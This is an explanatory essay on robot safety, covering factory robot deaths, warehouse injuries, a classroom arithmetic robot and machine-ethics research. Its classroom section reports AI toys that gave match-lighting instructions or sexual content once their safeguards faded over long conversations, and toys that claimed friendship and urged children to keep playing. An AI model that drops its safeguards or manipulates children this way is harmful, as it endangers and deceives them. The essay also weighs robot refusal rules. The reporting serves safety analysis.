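Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old mechanic, died in April 2025 at the car maker Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. He was repairing a large machine that washes engine parts, which a robot arm loads and unloads. Two colleagues went on a break and left him working alone, according to Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA*, a Serbian newspaper article based on the Detroit News's reporting of court documents. One returned a few minutes later and found him pinned between the robot arm and a conveyor. The medical examiner attributed his death to crushing injuries and traumatic asphyxia.

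How the arm was able to move is still disputed. His widow's lawsuit alleges that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe working procedures. It also alleges that somebody had used a special key to electronically bypass a safety mechanism on the washer, which let Adams work on the washer while the robot arm was not in a safe mode. *Corporate safety mantras fail*, an article on the car website ClubAlfa that is harshly critical of Stellantis, says the key was nicknamed a "cheater key". The family's lawyer told the Detroit News there was no evidence that Adams himself had used it.

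Fives Cinetic, which the lawsuit names as the washer's supplier, answered that the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures. The judge refused Stellantis's request to dismiss the case, so it can continue, but her ruling does not establish that the allegations are true. The official investigation was still open in August 2026.

If the main allegation is correct, the constraint existed and somebody switched it off. Several parties could then share responsibility. Whoever designed the washer decided whether a key could bypass its protection, Stellantis controlled who had access to such keys at the plant, and an unidentified person turned this one. But according to the court documents, a worker had also reported two days before the accident that the robot system moved while it was in a test mode. If that fault contributed to the accident, a safeguard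 may also have failed, and it matters how the employer responded to the report.

### A food factory in Goseong in 2026

On 21 September 2026, a robot that detects products and presses down to pack them stopped working at a food factory in Goseong, South Korea. According to the newspaper Seoul Shinmun, a worker in their forties and a colleague in their fifties went underneath to inspect it. The robot's arm then pressed the younger worker against the floor, and the worker died in hospital four days later.

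The police's working theory, as the newspaper reported on 28 September, was that the older colleague came out first, thought the other had also come out, and restarted the machine. The police were questioning the colleague and the owner about safety measures and possible negligence. The labour ministry had ordered work to stop and planned to examine whether anyone had broken safety law.

If the police's theory is right, any safeguards the robot had did not protect a person who was still underneath when somebody restarted it. The co-worker controlled the restart, but the employer and installer had decided whether one person could restart the robot without a check that the space was empty. Investigators had not yet established whether the factory had a lockout procedure or whether a sensor should have detected the worker.

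### Who controls the safeguards

Safety depends on several parties because each of them controls a different part of the installation.

| Who | What they control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whether the machine restarts by itself after a stop | The warehouse vehicle that resumed when a man cleared its path |
| Installer | Which entrances have safeguards and where the restart button goes | The welding line where a technician could step from one cell into the next |
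| Employer | Lockout, bypass keys, repairs, training and deadlines | The car-parts plant where supervisors went into the cell without lockout |
| Co-worker | Whether to press restart | The enclosure where a colleague reset the robot with an 18-year-old inside |

The examples show where each party had some control, but they do not settle who is legally to blame. An employer can also undo everyone else's precautions by issuing a bypass key or by allowing so little time for repairs that people skip lockout.

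How investigators classify an accident can hide this. Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 South Korean accidents to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions. The largest behaviour category, with 148 cases, is "access to dangerous places or parts". But an investigator could just as well classify many of these as unsafe conditions, because a person could reach the place while the robot was running. Lee and colleagues trace such behaviour to heavy workloads, haste and tight deadlines. They also found that none of the three companies' risk assessments they examined for robot work had considered stress or the way the company organised the work. One assessment listed 27 hazards, of which 21 were mechanical, four electrical and two ergonomic.

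The engineers installing the door-fitting arm can use these accidents to improve its fenced side. They could put the restart button where the person pressing it can see the whole area, and add a scanner inside the fence that blocks a restart while it detects anything. They could also give each technician a key that the arm needs to run, so nobody can start it while a technician has one in his pocket. These measures would probably have stopped the co-worker in the 2024 case. They would do less to protect a technician who needs to watch the arm move, or to stop a manager who keeps a spare key.

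### Injuries without a collision

A robot can stay within every limit on force and distance and still contribute to injuries, because it can set the pace for the people beside it. If the door-fitting arm takes 50 seconds per car instead of 60, the worker has to drive the bolts on 72 cars an hour instead of 60, or 96 more cars in an eight-hour shift. He has less time to rest his wrist between cars, and the arm has no sensor to detect that his wrist is sore.

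The Ohio claims include injuries of this kind. About a fifth of the claims, making up 27% of the total cost, were for overexertion and similar strains. Suresh and colleagues use this category both for lifting robot equipment and for repetitive or forceful movements while loading and unloading parts.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Those with robots had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. In a conventional warehouse, workers walk along the shelves to collect goods. In many robotic ones, robots bring the shelves to workers standing at a station. This spares the workers much of the walking and some of the heavy handling, which could explain why there were fewer severe injuries. But the next shelf arrives as soon as they finish with the last, so they may repeat the same reach and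 twist many more times an hour. Amazon does not choose at random which warehouses get robots, so other differences between the warehouses could also affect the comparison.

Amazon maintains that robots make its warehouses safer. In 2023, before the study was published, the company said that its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable incidents and 18% fewer lost-time incidents than its other sites in 2022. These figures can be consistent with the study, because the effect on total injuries depends on what share of injuries were severe to begin with. If a conventional site has 80 severe injuries and 20 non-severe ones, applying the study's percentages gives 48 and about 35, which is 17% fewer overall. If it has 50 of each, the result is 30 and about 89, or 19% more.

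The employer controls the pace of work, as it controls lockout. Amazon could have its robots deliver fewer shelves an hour without changing any of their safety functions, but each worker would then pack fewer orders.

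## What would a classroom robot have to be prevented from doing?

Most of the harm a classroom robot can do comes from what it says, what it records and how children come to regard it. Designers can prevent some of this harm as reliably as a gate switch keeps a factory robot from moving, but not all of it.

### What classroom robots do

In *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (2016), Sharkey describes four roles that researchers have given to robots in schools. A robot can stand in for the teacher, as the humanoid Saya did under a person's remote control. It can join the children as a companion, or pretend to need help so that a child has to teach it. It can also connect pupils with a distant human teacher, as the EngKey robot did for South Korean children whose English tutors were in the Philippines.

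The arithmetic robot coaches one child at a time while a human teacher runs the class. Sharkey considers this kind of use easier to defend than replacing the teacher, and suggests that children may be more willing to admit to a robot than to a person that they don't understand something.

As of 2016, there was little evidence about how well children learn from robots. Most of the studies Sharkey reviewed aimed to show that children would accept a robot and could learn from it, and did not compare it to a person. In one small comparison with human teachers, the robot did badly. Preliminary results were better for robots that pretend to need help, because even a struggling child can teach one something and feel competent. Sharkey argues in *Robot teachers* that robots cannot teach in any meaningful sense and that schools should use them only as educational tools. The designers of the arithmetic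 robot can accept this, since they are building a tool for practising sums.

### Pinched fingers and falls

Physical injury is the easiest harm to prevent, because designers can prevent most of it through the robot's physical design. They can cover the neck joint so that no gap closes on a finger when the head turns, bolt the base to the table so that a child cannot pull the robot onto her foot, and screw the battery compartment shut so that she cannot get at the battery. CBS News' *Maryland group shares annual "Trouble in Toyland" list ahead of holiday shopping* quotes a children's intensive-care doctor whose patient needed several operations on the oesophagus after swallowing a button battery.

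None of these measures requires the robot to detect anything or relies on the contact-force limits for factory robots, which are based on adults. They fail when somebody undoes them, for instance by unbolting the robot to use it in another classroom and leaving it near the edge of a desk.

### Unsuitable speech

Suppose the arithmetic robot speaks only from a script of 400 sentences. A teacher who spends fifteen seconds on each can read them all in 100 minutes and strike out any she would not say herself.

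A robot limited to scripted lines can still say one at the wrong time, such as "Brilliant!" to a child who has just mentioned that her grandmother died. Software can prevent some of these mistakes, for example by allowing praise only after a right answer. The robot can give a single neutral reply to anything it cannot match to an answer.

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, composes new sentences, so nobody can read them all beforehand. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ different strings of ten words, which is far too many to check even if only a tiny fraction make sense. Testers have to sample conversations and hope they resemble what children will say.

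Consumer tests of toys with built-in chatbots have shown what can go wrong. The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) tested four such toys in 2025 and seven in 2026. Combs (2025) reported that Kumma, a plush bear in the 2025 tests, gave detailed instructions for lighting a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than ten minutes. Its maker then made changes, and ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* (2026) lists it among the toys that had improved a year later.

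CBS News reported that all seven toys in the 2026 test gave some information about where to find dangerous household objects such as knives and bleach. Two gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Two, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, discussed sexually explicit topics.

KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that both toys began by treating the user as a child but lost that context as the conversation went on. The bunny's safeguards began to weaken after about 20 minutes and the panda's after 30 to 40. The panda also had a long-term memory, so switching it off and on did not restore the safeguards, and a younger child could resume a conversation where an older brother had left off.

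The testers were adults who questioned the toys at length to get past their safeguards, and they tested only seven products, so their results don't measure how often a child would hear such things by accident. Still, a tester who stopped after fifteen minutes could have passed both toys. R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, blames toy makers for putting weak safeguards on chatbots designed for adults. A letter to the US Federal Trade Commission from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) notes that OpenAI advises that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13.

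Even a good test result leaves some risk. If testers hold 3,000 realistic conversations without a single failure, they can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. If 300 pupils at a school each use the robot once a week for 40 weeks a year, they will have 12,000 conversations, and as many as twelve could still go wrong.

Designers can also combine the two methods. A language model can interpret what the child said and choose a reply from the 400 approved sentences. The model may choose a poor reply, but it cannot explain how to light a match unless an approved sentence does. This robot would be duller than the panda, and it could not find a new way to explain long division to a child who had not followed the first explanation.

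### Recording and sharing children's data

A robot has to sense a child to respond to her, but it rarely has to store what it sensed. Sharkey sees little reason to worry about a robot that reacts to sensor data without storing it, but the concern begins when a robot keeps records. One research robot she describes kept track of which children had interacted with it and even of friendship groups in the class.

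Cross told KERO that whatever a child says to one of these toys typically goes to several companies, which may store it. A privacy setting does not necessarily help. ConsumerAffairs reports that a toy called the Ropet Kamomo unexpectedly took pictures during the test even though its "Minor Mode" was on.

The arithmetic robot's ban on storing sound can be part of a stricter constraint that it store only a pupil number, the problem, the answer and the date, and process sound internally. To test this, an inspector can speak a known sentence to the robot, then copy its memory and search for any trace of the sentence. The inspector can also record all the robot's network traffic for a week to check whether it sends sound elsewhere.

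The most likely cause of failure is a later change. A software update could turn on a diagnostic log that records sound, or the school could connect the robot to a new service. Designers can make some changes impossible by leaving out the camera, since a cheap presence sensor is enough to detect that a child has sat down.

Even a short record can do harm. Wrong answers from one bad week could influence which group a child joins next year, and Sharkey asks how far schools should base educational decisions on such information. The robot could limit the harm by deleting individual answers at the end of each term, but the teacher may already have copied them into a spreadsheet.

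### Unfair marks and punishment

Sharkey's main objection to robot teachers concerns discipline. A robot in charge of a class would have to recognise disruptive behaviour and stop it, which would require understanding what children intend. A quiet child could be studying or sullenly refusing to take part, a noisy one could be contributing to the discussion or disrupting it, and either can change in seconds. To write rules for all this, a programmer would have to anticipate the situations that arise in a classroom, and Sharkey thinks there are too many. It is also unclear what punishments a robot could acceptably use.

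*Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), by the psychologist Bertram Malle, starts from the same difficulty but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Malle writes that teaching people "cannot simply rely on prior programming", because human behaviour is too complex and variable. He therefore wants robots to learn social norms as children do, by observing what people usually do and how others react when someone breaks a rule, and by being taught rules directly. He suggests showing them films and television, with human feedback, as a substitute for years of family life. Sharkey recounts that Malle and his colleague Matthias Scheutz also proposed that people might have to raise robots in human surroundings.

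Sharkey objected in 2017 that such proposals were very general and that hardly anyone had put them into practice. Language models have since learned many norms from human writing, which is fairly close to Malle's idea. But the behavior of the panda and the bunny suggests that a school should not rely on this alone. Both had evidently learned the norm of speaking differently to children, but they stopped following it within the hour. A better model might follow it for much longer, but the school would need evidence of that.

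Malle also grants that a robot with a limited role needs far fewer norms, and the arithmetic robot's role does not include discipline. The robot does not report who was talking, withhold a turn or lower a score for rudeness, and it does not need to work out why a child is quiet.

It can still treat children unfairly, because it marks their work. Sharkey expects speech recognition to work better for children without strong regional accents. (She recalls that in 2009 Hewlett-Packard's webcams could track white faces but not black ones, apparently because the developers had not noticed.) Suppose the arithmetic robot mishears 2% of one child's spoken answers and 8% of another's, and switches to easier problems after two wrong answers in a row. If both children answer every question correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance that the robot mishears any particular pair of answers is

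0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 for the first child, and 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 for the second.

A session of 20 questions has 19 pairs of consecutive questions. The robot will wrongly move the first child to easier work about once in 130 sessions, and the second about once in eight. It mishears the second child four times as often, and as a result it wrongly moves that child to easier work 16 times as often. The scores will also make the second child look worse at arithmetic.

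A classroom robot should be prevented from marking a spoken answer until the child has confirmed it, because the robot may mishear her. It displays the number it recognised, and she taps it or types the right one, so a recognition error takes only a few seconds to correct. This safeguard fails if she taps the number without checking it, so the designers should test it with children who have different accents and compare how often each group is marked incorrectly.

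### Pretending to be a friend

Children can become attached to a robot that seems to like them. Sharkey worries that a child might feel anxious when the robot is absent, or prefer it to classmates, who are less predictable and less obedient. A child who later realises that the robot would befriend anyone might trust other relationships less. A cuddly toy carries less of this risk because it does not move or reply, and the friendship comes from the child's imagination.

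Some makers encourage the attachment. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports on tests by Common Sense Media, an American group that assesses media and technology for families. When a child said "I think you're my best friend", the toys agreed. Denver7's *Are AI toys safe for kids?* adds that some toys in the PIRG tests tried to keep a child playing when she wanted to leave. In a poll cited by Common Sense Media (2026), 56% of parents explicitly did not want AI toys to serve as companions, while 22% did. The group advises against AI toys for children aged five and under, and urges caution up to the age of twelve.

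For a scripted robot, the constraint is easy to write and check. No sentence may claim a feeling or a friendship, or ask the child to stay. If a child calls the robot her best friend, it can reply, "I'm a machine for practising sums." The Miko robot was clingy in the 2025 test, but Cross found that it no longer was in 2026, so a maker can remove this behaviour.

However, words are only part of what makes a robot seem alive. Sharkey notes that a robot seems more sentient when it looks people in the eye. The arithmetic robot turns its head, so an eight-year-old may grow fond of it even if it never says anything friendly. The designers could fix the head in place, but children would then find the robot less engaging.

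The constraint also rules out robots that pretend to need help, because the child's effort depends on at least half-believing that the robot needs help. A designer could keep the exercise and drop the pretence by having the robot say, "Here is a sum with a mistake in it. Can you find it?" It would take an experiment to find out whether children would try as hard.

### Undue influence

Children may also accept what a robot says when they can see for themselves that it is wrong. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) tested 43 children aged seven to nine at a primary school in the Plymouth area of England. Each child looked at a line on a screen and chose which of three other lines was the same length. Twenty-one children did this alone. Each of the other 22 sat with three small humanoid robots that answered aloud first. In 12 of the 18 rounds, all three robots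 named the same wrong line.

In those 12 rounds, the children with robots made significantly more mistakes than the children working alone. In the other six, where the robots answered correctly, the two groups did not differ significantly, so distraction alone does not explain the extra mistakes. In the 12 rounds, 74% of the children's wrong answers matched the robots' answer.

We estimate from the published statistics that the children followed the robots in about 12% of their answers in those rounds. The 22 children gave 264 answers, and the reported test result fits 65 wrong ones, of which 48 matched the robots and 17 did not. Two of the three lines were wrong each time, so a child who simply misjudged the length would pick the robots' line about half the time. This means about 17 of the 48 matching answers were probably ordinary mistakes, and in the other 31 or so the child seems to have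 followed the robots.

Adults who took the same test with robots did no worse than adults who took it alone, but adults made more mistakes when three human actors gave wrong answers. The study was small, and because it did not test children with child actors, it does not establish whether children follow robots more or less than they follow one another. Vollmer and colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who introduced the robots. A school would give a robot the same authority, and probably more if the robot marks the children's work.

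The arithmetic robot is a single machine, and nobody has programmed it to be wrong. But Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* mentions a toy rabbit, sold as educational, that routinely misspelled "apple" in tests by NBC News. Another toy, from a Chinese company, described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China. A child is unlikely to realise that the spelling or the claim about Taiwan should be questioned.

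Designers can prevent both kinds of influence in a robot that only teaches arithmetic. The robot should calculate each answer with ordinary code, never with a language model, and its script should contain no opinions or recommendations. If the robot sets multiplications up to 12 × 12 and the matching divisions, there are 288 problems, and a program can check them all in less than a second. The remaining danger is that the robot asks a badly worded question, such as "How many threes are there in ten?", and marks a child wrong for correctly answering "three and a bit". She needs a way to dispute the mark and have the teacher settle it.

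### Failing to pass on a report of abuse

Of these harms, ignoring a child who reports abuse is the hardest to capture in a constraint, because the robot causes it by failing to act. Sharkey warns that children may confide secrets in a robot presented as a friend. If a child tells the arithmetic robot that somebody at home hurts her and it moves on to the next sum, she may conclude that telling someone does not help, or believe that an adult now knows.

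If the robot called the teacher after every remark that isn't about arithmetic, 30 children each making five such remarks a day would trigger 150 calls, and the teacher would soon ignore them. If it called only when it heard a word from a list of alarming words, it would call less often but would miss a sentence like "I don't like it when he comes in."

A language model could judge the remarks instead. With 190 school days, there are 28,500 of them a year. Suppose that one is a report of abuse, and that the model recognises 90% of such reports but also raises a false alarm for 1% of harmless remarks. The teacher would receive about 285 false alarms a year, or three every two days. She could cope with that many, but after months of false alarms she may not hurry to the one that matters. There is also a one in ten chance that the robot misses the report altogether. (All these figures are invented,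 and a school would have to measure its own.)

The robot should not be the only way for a child to get help. It can have a large red button that calls an adult, and a fixed reply to any remark it does not recognise: "I only understand sums. If you want to tell a grown-up something, press the red button." It should never promise to keep a secret or thank a child for telling it something. The call should appear on the teacher's own screen without stating the reason, because other pupils may be able to read the screen.

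The rule against storing sound means the robot cannot repeat what the child said. The teacher has to ask her, and she may not want to say it twice. But keeping recordings of every child all year in case one is needed would be much more intrusive. In Britain, as Sharkey notes, teachers have the duty to look after pupils' welfare, and a court would be unlikely to extend it to a robot.

### The specification of the arithmetic robot

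Put together, the constraints fit on one page.

| Subject | Rule | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Multiplication and division up to 12 × 12, how to use the robot, and how to reach an adult | Read all 400 sentences |
| Marking | Calculate every answer with ordinary code, and mark only what the child has confirmed | Run all 288 problems with right and wrong answers, and test children with different accents |
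| Stored data | Pupil number, problem, answer and date, deleted at the end of term | Copy the memory after a test session and again after the deletion date |
| Forbidden actions | Storing or sending sound or images, inferring emotions, announcing scores, punishing, claiming friendship, asking a child to stay | Inspect the parts, the script and a week of network traffic |
| Length of session | Stop after 15 minutes and clear everything except the stored data | Compare the robot's state before and after a session |
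| Calls to the teacher | When a child presses the button or disputes a mark, when a remark may be a report of abuse, and when the robot has a fault | Act out each case, and measure missed reports and false alarms |

Most of these checks have a definite answer. The tests for accents and for reports of abuse instead yield error rates, and somebody at the school has to decide what rate is acceptable. The table omits discouragement because there is still no test for it.

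If a language model wrote the robot's replies, inspectors could still check stored data and marking as before, provided the model ran inside the robot and did not do the arithmetic. They could check the limits on topics only by testing a sample of replies. They would also need to test samples to check that the robot doesn't claim to be a child's friend or ask a child to stay, which they could otherwise confirm by reading the script.

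### What the law requires

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition, as the Act defines it, uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Some researchers had hoped to use such signals for teaching. Sharkey describes an experiment in which a robot told people a story while a headset measured their brain activity. When their attention appeared to drop, the robot spoke louder and gestured. Listeners remembered significantly more of the story than when the robot gestured at random or not at all.

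The ban rules out one possible way to avoid humiliating a child. A robot that could detect from a child's face that praise embarrassed her might learn to praise her more quietly, but a school in the EU may not use one for that purpose. The law gives priority to the child's privacy. It also protects her from a robot that misreads her emotions, since, as Sharkey points out, a pupil's strong arousal may have nothing to do with the lesson.

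The AI Act generally classifies an AI system as high-risk if it evaluates learning outcomes in education, including when the results steer what a pupil learns next. Providers of such systems have duties that include risk management, data quality and human oversight. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force in July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for education. The arithmetic robot steers learning when it picks an easier problem. If it picks problems using a fixed rule that a person wrote, the part that does this may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. A model that had learned from data how to choose the next problem would probably be covered.

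Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* says the Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. The ban is worded more generally, to cover AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. A regulator would therefore have to show more than that a toy had told a child where to find matches.

According to Common Dreams, New York has passed a five-year ban on selling toys that contain AI chatbots, and California has passed a four-year moratorium on making and selling toys with companion chatbots for children under 16. As described there, both laws are about chatbots in toys, so they probably wouldn't affect a scripted robot that a school buys for arithmetic practice. They might apply if a company added a chatbot to the same robot and sold it to parents as a toy.

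## Does the robot need to reason about ethics, or are fixed limits enough?

People set every limit on the door-fitting arm and the arithmetic robot in advance, and neither machine works out whether an act is wrong. A few researchers have tried to build robots that come closer to doing so. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to equip real robots with moral principles, even limited ones: a medication robot by Susan and Michael Anderson, and a rescue robot that Winfield had built with other colleagues.

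### A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine

The Andersons put their program into Nao, a humanoid robot about 60 centimetres tall. It can find a patient, bring a medicine, talk, and email an overseer, who would usually be a physician. The ethical difficulty begins when the patient says no. As Scientific American describes it, the robot then has to balance three duties:

- making sure that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine
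- preventing the harm that could come from missing it
- respecting the autonomy of the patient, whom the designers assume to be a competent adult

Philosophers call these *prima facie* duties, meaning that a person should fulfil each one unless a stronger duty overrides it. Reminding the patient too often or reporting her too soon violates the duty to respect her autonomy.

A learning program used cases that people had already judged to derive a principle for when one duty should override another. Under this principle, the robot should challenge a patient's refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The program did all its learning while the Andersons were designing the software.

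For each medicine, the physician enters when it is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm takes to develop, the most good the medicine could do, and how long until that benefit is lost. The robot uses these entries to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated as time passes.

In this example with invented numbers, a heart tablet is due at noon. On a scale from 0 to 4, the physician enters a maximum harm of 4, reached after eight hours, and a maximum benefit of 2, lost after four hours. If the harm and the lost benefit grow evenly, each rises by half a point an hour. Suppose the robot repeats its reminder every hour once the harm reaches 1 or the lost benefit reaches 3, and emails the physician when the harm reaches 2.

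| Time | Harm | Benefit lost | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 0 | Offers the tablet and accepts the refusal |
| 1 p.m. | 0.5 | 0.5 | Waits |
| 2 p.m. | 1 | 1 | Reminds the patient |
| 3 p.m. | 1.5 | 1.5 | Reminds her again |
| 4 p.m. | 2 | 2 | Emails the physician |

If the medicine is a painkiller with the same benefit, and missing it does no harm, the harm stays at 0 and the lost benefit never passes 2, so the robot offers the tablet at noon and then leaves her alone. AZoRobotics reports that the real robot also backs off when the missed drug is only a painkiller.

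The result depends heavily on what the physician enters. If she types four hours instead of eight for the heart tablet, the harm rises by a point an hour, so the robot reminds the patient at one o'clock and sends the email at two. The robot would have no way to detect from the calculation that the physician made a typing error, or that the patient is refusing because her daughter already gave her the tablet at breakfast.

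The robot's behavior also depends on the principle it follows. Sharkey quotes one derived by the Andersons' earlier program, which advised health workers. Under this principle, a health worker should challenge a refusal only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous. The health worker would therefore not challenge a well-informed patient who freely refused her heart tablet, whereas the robot in the example returns to her at two o'clock. A hospital would have to decide which response it wanted.

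While working, the robot compares a few numbers with thresholds, much as the door-fitting arm compares a distance with 1.5 metres. Unlike a list of fixed limits, it can handle any medicine the physician describes, so nobody has to write a separate rule for each drug. It could also cite its principle if somebody asked why it had come back. Sharkey thinks the work is better described as being about patient reminders than about ethical agents.

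The arithmetic robot could use a similar design to decide whether to set a child another hard problem, switch to an easier one or end the session. Its duties might be to help her learn, avoid discouraging her and respect her wish to stop. A physician can look up how soon harm follows a missed dose, but the robot would have to balance its duties using somebody's guesses about the maximum harm that a tenth wrong answer would do to a particular child and how many minutes that harm would take to occur.

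### A robot that simulates its next actions

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, proposed a *consequence engine*, a module that simulates each of a robot's possible next actions and rules out those predicted to end in harm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu illustrate it with a robot near a person who is about to walk into a hole. They score the danger to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a low-speed collision.

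| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine permits the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it permits only the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the robot has to move ahead and to the right, and bump into her.

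Winfield stressed on Robohub that the engine does not control the robot and only rules actions out. The difference hardly matters in this example, because the engine rules out three of the four actions and leaves only one.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot*, Winfield explains that the engine judges actions by their consequences because a simulation can estimate them. He finds it much harder to see how to build a robot with ethics based on duties or virtues. The Andersons built their robot around duties, but it too needs estimates of harm and benefit before it can apply those duties.

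### The trials of 2014

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena measuring 220 by 180 centimetres. Robot A had the engine. One or two others, H and H2, stood in for people. These stand-ins drove forward and steered away from obstacles, but they could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software.

A tracking system supplied everyone's position, and the simulator ran on a laptop because it needed more computing power than the e-puck had. It ran about 600 times as fast as real time, so it could cover 300 seconds of movement in half a second. Every half second, it simulated the next ten seconds for each of about 30 possible actions.

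In the first trial, robot A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. It went around the hole every time. In the second trial, H was also heading for the hole. In every run, robot A left its route and drove in front of H, whose obstacle avoidance turned it away from the hole. Robot A then continued to its goal.

In the third trial, H and H2 both headed for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, robot A rescued both of them in 3, one in 16 and neither in 14. In one of the failures, A had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, but it wavered between the two robots and by 10.5 seconds was too late to reach either. Winfield (2014) describes a similar run in *On internal models part 2* as one with "really great dithering".

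Robot A dithered because its engine gave neither rescue priority and its controller kept no record of what it had just been doing. When it did rescue one, it was largely by chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the engine sometimes detected one danger first, and A set off before the engine detected the other.

The robot would probably have saved more of them if it had been programmed to finish whichever rescue it started. That is ordinary programming, although a split-second difference could then decide whom it saved. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), Winfield, one of the eight contributors, says the experiments taught him that it is a fallacy to think robots can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people. The robot's dithering is weak evidence for that, because a simple tie-breaking rule, such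 as always saving the one on the left, would have prevented it.

The trials show that, under favourable conditions, a simple robot can predict a harm and act in time to prevent it. The laptop had the exact positions of the hole and every robot, and the stand-ins moved predictably. Winfield and colleagues add that A could not have responded to changes in its surroundings, because they had programmed its model of the arena in advance. They do not claim that an ethicist would call A ethical.

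A consequence engine could not replace the scanner on the door-fitting arm. If it updated every half second, as in the trials, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 80 centimetres between predictions. Engineers could add it on top of the existing limits, for instance to choose the path least likely to make the arm stop for someone. They should leave out the rescues, because to keep a worker from backing into the path of a forklift truck, the arm would have to swing a steel door at him based on a prediction that might be wrong.

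### Robots that refuse a command

A robot may also have to predict harm when someone else tells it what to do. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, gives the example of a kitchen robot standing behind a chef. Somebody tells it to pick up a knife and walk forward. Neither command is dangerous alone, so a list of forbidden commands would not stop the robot from walking into the chef with the knife.

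Scheutz's *Why robots need to be able to say no* proposes a general rule that a robot may refuse an instruction if carrying it out could cause harm. The robot must therefore infer the consequences of the instruction and compare them with its programmed principles. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (2015) presents a first attempt at a system that detects some norm violations while it acts. If every available action would break a norm, the system consults a separate program for ethical reasoning, and it records what the robot did so that the robot can justify its actions afterwards.

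Taken literally, the rule would let a robot refuse nearly everything, because almost any movement could cause harm. Programmers have to specify how likely and how severe the harm must be before the robot may refuse. The rule also permits refusal without requiring it, so something else has to determine when the robot refuses.

The consequences of even simple requests are difficult to predict. Scheutz points out that a ball thrown out of a window may land harmlessly in a yard or make a driver swerve. A child could also trick the robot by pretending to play catch and then ducking in front of an open window. To refuse that throw, the robot would have to work out what the child intended. Scheutz acknowledges that his programs are a long way from handling such cases.

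The door-fitting arm can already refuse a command without predicting anything. If a technician presses the start button while the gate is open, the arm stays still. Simulation is more useful when the integrator loads a new path, because software can reject a path that passes through where the worker stands. For a robot with one job, this check can run before production begins, with nobody near the arm.

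Refusing a command can also be dangerous. A robot that refused every command to move while touching a person would have kept the operator in the 1984 accident trapped, so engineers would have to exempt movements that release somebody.

Scheutz also gives the example of a student who orders her robot tutor to do all her homework. The arithmetic robot does not need to predict the effect on her education, because its designers can make it give hints before answers. If a child asks for a classmate's score, the robot has no action that would reveal it.

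### What the proof covers

A robot that handles situations nobody listed is harder to test than one with 180 cases. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) therefore tries formal verification, which uses techniques such as model checking to prove that a system has a stated property.

They rewrote the consequence engine so that their model-checking software could examine it, and replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two simulated people began along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

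The software proved that the robot always reached its goal. It could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and the person it needed to reach. Dennis and colleagues did prove the weaker property that if the robot had registered both that a person was in danger and that it had a safe path to them, it never later registered that the person had fallen in.

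This proof held for both people. Dennis and colleagues explain that the robot never had to choose between them because it always began by moving to the far corner, which put the hole between it and the second person. In a further calculation, the first person never fell in, but the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. A property can therefore be true in every reachable state while the system still fails to protect somebody most of the time.

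They also tested the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each of which could lead to any, all or none of four outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That allows 2⁴ = 16 sets of outcomes per action and 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations for four actions. In every combination, the engine selected an action predicted to put the person in the hole only if every other action would do the same. It selected an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every other action would either do the same or put the person in the hole or in a collision.

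The proof therefore covers the step from predicted outcomes to a choice of action. It would guarantee that a door-fitting arm with this engine never picked an option that it had ranked as worse for people. But it would still rest on several assumptions, any of which could fail in the plant:

| Assumption | How it could fail on the arm |
|---|---|
| The sensors detect everyone | A worker leans over the scanner's beam |
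| The predictions are correct | The worker bends down for a bolt when the simulation has him walking on |
| The ranking of outcomes is right | The engineers rank a dropped door as better than a light touch, and the door lands on a foot |
| One action ahead is far enough | The arm takes a path that is safe now but leaves it where every next move passes close to somebody |
| The robot runs the program that the researchers checked | The integrator rewrites it for another controller and introduces an error |

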